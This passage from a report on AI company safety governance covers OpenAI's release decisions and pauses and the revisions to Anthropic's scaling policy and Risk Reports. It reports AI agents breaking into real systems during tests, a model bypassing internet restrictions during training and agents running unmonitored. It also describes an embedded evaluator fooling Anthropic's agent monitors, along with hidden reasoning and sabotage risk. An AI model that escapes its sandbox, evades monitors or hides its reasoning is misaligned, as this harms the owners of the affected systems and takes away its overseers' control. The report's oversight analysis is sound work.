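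Again, a good result from live users outweighed a bad sign from inside the company. This time, though, OpenAI checked the live conversations for harmful answers instead of relying on users' approval. It also published the bad result and said it would keep investigating the discrepancy. The decision may have been right, since the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and the model still did better on them than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 83.9%. But OpenAI does not say in the card what score would have blocked the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the self-harm test had any more power to block a release than the testers did in 2025.

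### Would a veto for testers stop good releases?

One objection to OpenAI's promise is that experienced testers' impressions are unreliable. Their tastes may not match those of 500 million users, and they may dislike a new version simply because they are used to the old one. The reaction to GPT-5 gives this objection some support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that the safer model was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. Testers who prefer restraint and have a veto could block harmless warmth that most people want.

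Rough arithmetic also supports the objection. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers veto 80% of the harmful updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would veto 8 harmful ones and 18 good ones, so more than two-thirds of their vetoes would be mistakes.

But without being a veto, a warning could still require the company to delay the launch until someone has designed and run a test to check the testers' impression. At the rates above, testers would object to about a quarter of updates. GPT-4o had five major updates in a year, so OpenAI would face one or two such delays a year. If each lasted a week, it would be much less disruptive than an emergency rollback.

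In April 2025 the test would have been easy to design. Staff could have written 200 messages describing bad ideas, collected answers from the old and new versions, and asked people who didn't know which version wrote each answer to count the undeserved praise. If the old version had praised 10% of the ideas and the new one 30%, the difference would have been about five times its standard error, far too large to be chance.

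The company would also have to decide who can end the delay. The October memo linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A manager with that target has a strong reason to dismiss the testers' concerns as vague. The decision would be safer with someone whose pay and appraisal do not depend on usage, as the 2011 banking guidance recommended for validators.

Sometimes testers cannot explain what bothers them about an update, so there is no obvious test to write. OpenAI could release such an update to its alpha volunteers first and ask them to describe what they notice.

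## Anthropic's evaluation schedule and risk reports, 2023–2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried to decide in advance when its models need testing. Since September 2023 it has set the rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic handles less extreme problems elsewhere, so a fault like ChatGPT's flattery would not trigger an evaluation under this policy.

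Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026, five of them since that February. The triggers changed twice:

| Versions | From | What makes an assessment due |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable or riskier |

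### How effective compute works as a trigger

AI models improve because developers use more computing power and find better training methods. Effective compute combines the two. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it by performance. If effective compute has grown by a factor of K, the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with K times as much training compute.

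Suppose Anthropic trains a model with 2.5 times as much computing power as the last one it tested in full, using methods that are 1.6 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 2.5 × 1.6 = 4, so a full evaluation is due. If the methods were only 1.2 times as efficient, effective compute would have grown by a factor of 3, and the evaluation could wait.

In practice, nobody knows the 1.6 in advance. Anthropic planned to measure a model's performance during training on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and compare it with what more compute alone would have achieved. The result depends partly on which datasets the company picks and how it weights them. Anthropic called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

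Anthropic needed a second trigger because a finished model can become more capable as people find better prompts, fine-tune it or connect it to tools. Anthropic had no way to express these gains as effective compute, so it used calendar time instead. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full evaluation.

Whether the six-month trigger or the fourfold-compute trigger comes first depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute to illustrate another point. At that rate, effective compute would triple in six months and quadruple in about seven and a half, so the six-month trigger would come first. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and quadruple in under four months. With only the six-month trigger,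 it could then grow ninefold between evaluations.

When a full evaluation was due, Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways someone could misuse each dangerous capability, test for them, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. It had to test models without their safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. Ideally, the testing and the decision would take about a month.

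If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold and strengthen its safeguards. Missing evidence therefore counted against the model, as it is supposed to under the US agencies' stop rule.

### Four lapses in the first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates:

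- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update.
- Some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.
- In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy.

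The late finish is the easiest of these to notice and probably matters least. The missing elicitation is much more serious because it can make a dangerous model look safe. The missing techniques included chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers have the model reason step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which they collect several answers and keep the best one. If a model succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker who can recognize a correct answer would keep trying, so the 10% figure would badly understate the danger.

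The buffer was meant to cover growth between tests. Without one, a pass shows only that the model was below the danger level on the day of the test. If a model would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, and the next full test comes after a fourfold increase, the model should still be below the danger level by a factor of 1.5 at that test. Anthropic said that its techniques could not give such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

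Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is believable for the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's, but the conclusion rests partly on the evaluations that were missing elicitation. The company deserves credit for publishing the list.

### Better tests or a looser rule?

Anthropic then lengthened the interval from three months to six. It said the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

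This is plausible. If a full round takes about a month, a quarterly schedule takes four months of the team's year and a half-yearly one takes two. A team in a hurry would also probably skip elicitation.

A sceptic would reply that Anthropic broke its own rule and then changed the rule to fit. Anthropic dealt with three of the four lapses by rewriting the policy to lengthen the interval, resolve the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks and drop the fixed buffer. For the fourth, the missing elicitation, it promised to track such gaps systematically. But the same revision replaced the first version's figure of 1% of compute for elicitation with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers.

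A three-day delay also does not justify adding three months to the interval between evaluations. Anthropic could have allowed a two-week grace period, or kept a short quarterly check between full half-yearly rounds, like the banks' annual review. Version 2 did provide for short preliminary assessments, but Anthropic promised only to do them "routinely".

Anthropic's reason would be easier to accept if its later tests had clearly improved, but the evidence on autonomy is disappointing. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it introduced the framework on which Anthropic based the policy. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that by February 2026 most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to be informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. Rapid progress explains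 some of this, since it would have saturated most test suites.

On balance, the longer interval between evaluations was defensible. But Anthropic was wrong to remove the numerical minimum for elicitation just after finding that it had done too little, because outsiders lost one of the few ways to tell a rushed evaluation from a careful one.

### From test rounds to Risk Reports

Saturated tests were a particular problem for one threshold in version 2, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work it was given.

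Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3, which required regular reports of this kind. The new version also dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

A system card covers one new model, while a Risk Report explains how the capabilities, threats and safeguards of many models fit together, how large the remaining risk is, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The report must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards Anthropic last described. The first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists all Claude models by release date, which is in effect a public inventory.

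The new schedule is stricter than the old one because Anthropic must publish a report at least twice a year, but it is looser because it sets deadlines for reports and not for tests. Anthropic has to present evaluations for each model a report covers, but it can analyse similar models together, and version 3.4 does not require it to repeat tests it has already run.

### Which models a Risk Report has to cover

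Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It gives each Risk Report a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model available to the public on that date.

Anthropic has to include an internal model in a Risk Report only if it has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are high-stakes misalignment and automated research and development. High-stakes misalignment broadly means that an AI system with access to important assets carries out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets the condition for inclusion.

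Between risk reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those models.

Anthropic's policy does not require a separate risk analysis for every new model. In April 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview between its Risk Reports. In May it released Claude Opus 4.8 after running the policy's evaluations on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so no separate analysis was required.

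Both rules depend on the word "significantly". The 30-day period for an internal model starts when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff begin using the model. Version 3.4 has no numerical threshold like the fourfold increase in effective compute in version 2, which an outsider with the company's data could in principle have checked.

### What the August 2026 report covered

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July. This used the full 30-day allowance it had introduced five weeks earlier. Anthropic added the allowance because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards, and staff can't easily add recent events at short notice. Its reason for the longer interval in 2024 was similar.

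Under this allowance, the Risk Report did not have to cover an important model, Claude Opus 5. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the coverage date fell before Opus 5's release in late July. Customers were already using the model when the report became available. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, almost seven months after the release, although Opus 5's system card fills some of the gap.

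The report covered two unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes Anthropic's disclosures about them in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and only Anthropic's own staff will use it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

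It is unclear whether Model 2 is "significantly" riskier than earlier models. It is only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than its successor Mythos 5, so the test may be noisy. Still, Model 2 stands out more on this test than on the general index, and automated research is one of the two risks that bring an internal model into scope.

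Anthropic can also add models to a Risk Report voluntarily, so the rules may not have required it to include Models 1 and 2, and a future report could leave out a similar model.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Lighter testing makes some sense for misuse, since far fewer people can misuse a model that never leaves the company. That reasoning does not apply to misalignment, for which the internal launch matters most. Anthropic's own policy describes sabotage as most applicable, in the near term, to systems used extensively inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

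Under version 3.4, review of internal launches happens mostly after the fact. If Anthropic starts using an in-scope model internally between Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This review is useful for learning from mistakes, but it may come months after a bad deployment and cannot prevent it.

### Faults that came to light late

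In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from high-stakes misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In three of them, Claude models had broken into real computer systems because testers had misconfigured the test environment. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misaligned behaviour, because the company found these break-ins only when it reviewed old records after events at OpenAI. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents.

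Another fault had lasted much longer. Anthropic uses separate models, called classifiers, to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors, about 133 million in total. The first Risk Report came out nine months into that period, so the people who wrote and reviewed it evidently missed the fault.

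Anthropic had an inventory of its models, but the problem was in a particular use of them. Even thorough testing of the classifiers would not have revealed that one group of users was not going through them. To find the gap, the company would have had to list every route by which people reach a model and check each one. Anthropic acknowledged that finding this gap makes it more likely that there are others like it.

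Mowshowitz lists other admissions in the report, including that in one case AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. He was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had volunteered so much information. The reports do seem to make faults public, though some had lasted for months.

### Thresholds that change

Anthropic has also revised its danger thresholds and the protections attached to them. In May 2025, the month it first released models with the biological-weapons classifiers, it decided that the matching security standard did not have to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now depends on whether a model can replace scarce human experts.

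In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research. A model now reaches it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have brought before. Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

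Each change has a reason. Insiders are few, and Anthropic thinks misuse of the biological capability is more likely to come from many users bypassing the safeguards than from theft of the model. It says the research threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which steady progress may not indicate. Some revisions also tightened the policy. Since July, for example, Anthropic has had to disclose, at least in general terms, when it removes material from a public Risk Report.

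Mowshowitz argues that a company should honour its thresholds even when it believes crossing one would be harmless, because commitments exist for such cases. He accepts that companies must be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to make them strict, but he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to an approaching event. He also thinks Anthropic's release decisions so far look good.

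His objection is strongest where one threshold serves several purposes. The threshold for automated research also determines when Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report. If the company raises or narrows that threshold, it also postpones the outside review.

### Who checks Anthropic's reports

Version 3.4 requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

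Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request an external review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz says the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

The rules for reviewers are good. Reviewers need expertise in dangerous capabilities and in how tests can mislead, and neither they nor their organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Their success should not depend entirely on work from companies like Anthropic. They see an almost unredacted report and can publish their criticisms, as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

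The timing of the external review is weaker. Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that follow from it, then send it to the board and the Trust. External reviewers get it within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. They can embarrass the company, but they cannot easily change a decision it has already made. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external review before the board and the Trust see the report. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

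About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would notice a report published three days late but probably not weak elicitation. Internally, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which raised a concern about the evidence for its own alignment. Claude's review may help find weak arguments, but it should not count as independent.

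### What METR found

METR has twice reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports in a way that resembles full external review, although no rule required it. In the first, METR (2026) examined the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR reviewed that too.

The second review, METR (2026), published in May, was more critical. It covered the February Risk Report's section on automated research and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of its automating any kind of research and development was therefore very low. Because most tests were saturated, the evidence for the first claim came mainly from the staff survey, in which METR found faults.

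Even a well-designed survey of 16 people would be weak evidence. If all 16 had said that the model could not do the job, and they were a random sample of a large staff, as many as 17% of their colleagues could still disagree (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The respondents were also judging their own employer's product. It makes sense to ask staff, because they know better than outsiders what an entry-level researcher does, but their opinions are better used to supplement a measurement than to replace it.

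Anthropic again agreed to revise its text, and METR published an updated review. As with bank validators, such a change is some evidence of effective challenge. But the change was to a document, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use since February. By May, Anthropic had also published its analysis of the stronger Mythos Preview.

### An evaluator inside the company

A METR researcher also spent weeks working at Anthropic with access to internal systems, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour.

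The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that a current model would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Today's models do most of their complicated planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read.

That conclusion holds only as long as models cannot plan much without writing it down. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that they are still poor at this. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now but notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, where a model may know it is being watched. An evaluator would therefore have to repeat the exercise as models improve, and an obvious time to do so is when a new model is better at hidden reasoning.

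A reviewer probably could not have learned as much from a document. Even if Anthropic had described its monitors accurately in a Risk Report, readers would not have known how easy the monitors were to fool. An embedded evaluator can also examine internal models before they appear in any report, which would help with models like Model 2.

An embedded evaluator who works beside the company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and one who depends on the company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Version 3.4 has detailed rules on conflicts of interest for people who review Risk Reports, but it does not provide for embedded evaluators. For these evaluators to provide effective challenge, Anthropic would have to decide which systems they can see, whether they can publish without its approval, and who has to respond when they object to an internal launch.

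## Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Evaluators' objections have little effect if companies never pause work on their models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work on their own models more than once, which provides some evidence of how AI companies stop, what they keep running, and when they start again.

Most of these stops followed a series of break-ins. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then found the three break-ins by Claude when it reviewed 141,000 of its old test runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar admissions by Meta in August and Google in September. All the break-ins happened during tests, so evaluation was one of the activities the companies had to consider stopping.

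| Stop | What set it off | What halted | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face break-in, then doubts about the hacking ability of a new model, Astra | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, the largest planned training run, and some Astra training and tests | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins found in its own test records | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Pause in training environments lasted several weeks |
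| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorized internet access during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Release of the model | Apparently still held back |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | In force |

Anthropic described its summer pauses in its 31 August post on monitoring its agents. The entry for GPT-6.1 Astra is based on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which still cites the model as an example of one the company is holding back.

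### What set the stops off

By the end of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of voluntary rules first published in December 2023, uses that label for a model that can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

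This is the closest any of the five came to a stop rule in the sense used here. OpenAI had defined the threshold before it had the model, and it acted on a doubt instead of waiting to confirm the rating. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, so waiting would have meant more than three extra weeks of Astra work under the weaker controls.

The other pauses had no published condition. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns, and said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. This was a better outcome than in April 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite similar unease among testers. But outsiders don't know how much unauthorized behaviour OpenAI would have accepted.

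Anthropic's delay in November is unusual because nothing had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Stopping before an incident is cheaper than stopping after one, but it is also easier to skip, since nobody outside the company would have noticed if Anthropic had started pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) in November as planned.

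### Who decided

The companies made all five decisions themselves. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said that OpenAI had paused because its models were improving faster than expected, and that this fitted its commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety work. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

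A chief executive can decide on a six-week delay, but when an agent is attacking someone's network, whoever is on duty has to stop it within minutes. OpenAI set out a rule for this in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI aims for its monitoring software to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This default is sensible because it has the teams pause when they are unsure.

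The arrangement had its first known test about a month later, on 20 September, when a model in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were then confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, which was five times the limit for the most serious alerts, if this was one of them. When three teams get the same alert, each may wait for the others, so the rule would be stronger if it named one person on each shift who has to stop the run.

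### What halted and what continued

None of these pauses shut down a whole company. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products. OpenAI had first paused all use of its strongest models in research computing clusters where they could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. This takes more effort than restarting everything at once, but it lets safe work resume early.

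Anthropic's hold on general releases is also limited, since it applies only to new advanced models. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its top lines, Mythos and Fable. Its customers therefore lose little in the short run.

The September pause was the broadest. OpenAI stopped "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. Customers apparently kept their access, since OpenAI later spoke of resuming training and "internal inference". So for up to eleven days, customers were using OpenAI's models while its staff could not run many of the usual tests on the strongest ones.

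### When a stop halts the tests too

Managers pause work because they have learned that they understand their models less well than they thought, but the pause then prevents them from finding out more. Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations just after learning that Claude had attacked real companies. In August, OpenAI suspended many Astra workloads, including some evaluations, within days of deciding that the model might be unusually dangerous.

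Coverage can fall quickly in such a period. The firm from the beginning of this report has 500 system-risk pairs and current evidence for 210 of them, or 42%. Suppose updates make five results a day out of date, and testers normally replace them at the same rate. If testing stops for eleven days while updates continue, only 155 pairs, or 31%, will still have current evidence.

The companies nevertheless had good reasons to stop testing. The July break-ins happened during evaluations, and the victims had not agreed to take part. A company that keeps running such tests in an environment it no longer trusts puts outsiders at risk. The results may also be unreliable, because a model that has reached the internet may have found the answers there.

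A halt to testing doesn't have to be total. Many evaluations only require a model to answer questions, without running code or using a network, and are much safer to continue. The wording of OpenAI's September pause may have allowed them, if "with tool-use" applied to evaluation as well as inference. Staff can also learn from old records without running a model, as Anthropic did with its 141,000 test runs. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

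Some evaluations need tools, and companies need a secure place to run them. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, which made the gap in testing shorter than if commercial work had taken priority. The gap would have been shorter still if such an environment had existed in July.

While a required evaluation is paused, the company can also delay any release that depends on it. Otherwise, a pause meant to reduce risk can lead the company to release a model with less testing than usual.

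### What allowed a restart

For the summer pause, OpenAI said it wanted safeguards it had validated and more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended and accept human oversight. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, reported that OpenAI had restarted its large run four days earlier, after the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI never published a score that the models had to reach.

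The same post includes some evidence from tests that OpenAI modelled on the July incident. In these tests, a model could try to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, these are the company's own tests, and a model may behave better if it recognizes a test. The number of tests was also limited, so a result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero.

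About three weeks after the large run restarted, the September incident revealed a gap in the new controls. This time, OpenAI said during the pause that it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further red teaming. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already penalized the behaviour.

To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The eleven days seem to run from the incident, but the wider pause was shorter because OpenAI decided on it later. The exercise is good evidence of serious work because it led to repairs. It presumably also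 required running capable models with tools, which OpenAI had paused. That exception is reasonable, but a stop rule should state it in advance.

OpenAI did not need outside approval to restart training. On 22 October, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The European Central Bank, by contrast, normally checks a bank's repairs before lifting a restriction.

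Anthropic's condition is looser than either of OpenAI's. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. That leaves the decision to managers who will be keen to begin after waiting at least six weeks.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Conditions for halting were once standard in AI companies' safety policies. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies, and all of them had such conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its policy's commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The new version still provides for a delay when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, but not when they are close behind.

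Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while its competitors carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the strongest models. This could make the world more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Amodei still broadly holds this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also says that a leading company has more power to move its competitors towards good practices, though he admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

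Critics have two answers. The first, also raised in the dispute over Anthropic's danger thresholds, is that a promise is worth little if the company can rewrite it. This complaint predates the February change. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without first publishing all the definitions and warning-sign tests for the next level of risk, although it had promised in 2023 to do so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic's defence that it had followed the policy then in force was true, but it did not answer the objection that the company could rewrite its promises.

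The other answer is that every company can make the same argument. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both slow down. Whatever the other does, each has a reason to carry on, because it can gain customers if the other slows down and avoid losing them if the other doesn't. So both carry on and end up with an outcome they like less. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's reasoning describes it accurately, but a policy that lets each company pause only when it is ahead won't get both to slow down.

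Events since February have weakened Anthropic's argument somewhat. OpenAI paused on its own in the summer and again in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's rise proves little, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. Fortune (2026) observed in September that the two companies now seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

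However, these pauses were short. The longest was six weeks, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would probably not put a company too far behind, but a six-month pause might, and the old pledge had no time limit. Anthropic could instead have promised, for example, to pause for up to eight weeks whatever its competitors did, and to publish its reasons if it then went ahead without adequate safeguards. It would have lost at most some of its lead, and outsiders could have checked whether it kept its word.

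### New rules for training and research

OpenAI has moved towards more written rules since the summer. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI wants to apply them earlier, to training, and calls this an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to predict than aircraft.

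The proposal has several features of effective challenge. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review it, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
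- If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, a prepared plan pauses every run that depends on it.
- A senior leader answers for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.

The September incident shows how a written assumption can serve as a trigger for a pause, provided that someone checks whether it still holds. OpenAI said its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the model did reach the internet, part of the argument for running the model was false, so nobody needed to debate how dangerous it was.

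The veto is the most valuable item on the list and the hardest to assess from outside. Everyone who holds it is an OpenAI executive working towards the same release dates. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. But it said only that a committee of safety advisers "may" review these decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders would learn much more about the process if they knew how many runs the executives had vetoed, changed or delayed.

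Anthropic's new rule addresses the narrower risk that AI systems will help build their successors faster than people can check the work. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company calls the wait experimental and sees it as a small first step towards a speed limit.

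The wait gives testers some time before the model can influence its successors, but two weeks is about half the time Anthropic once said it would ideally need for a full evaluation and decision. As described, the wait ends after 14 days whether or not the model has passed a test, so the research can apparently begin before evaluators have finished. The rule would be stronger if the 14 days were a minimum and the model also had to pass a set of tests.

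The speed of Anthropic's progress makes this more urgent. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. The estimated rate is also uncomfortably close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which mentions a doubling in the rate of AI progress. METR's figure covers only one kind of task, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it is a strong reason for the company to publish a new decision on whether it has.

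### Could an outsider stop a company?

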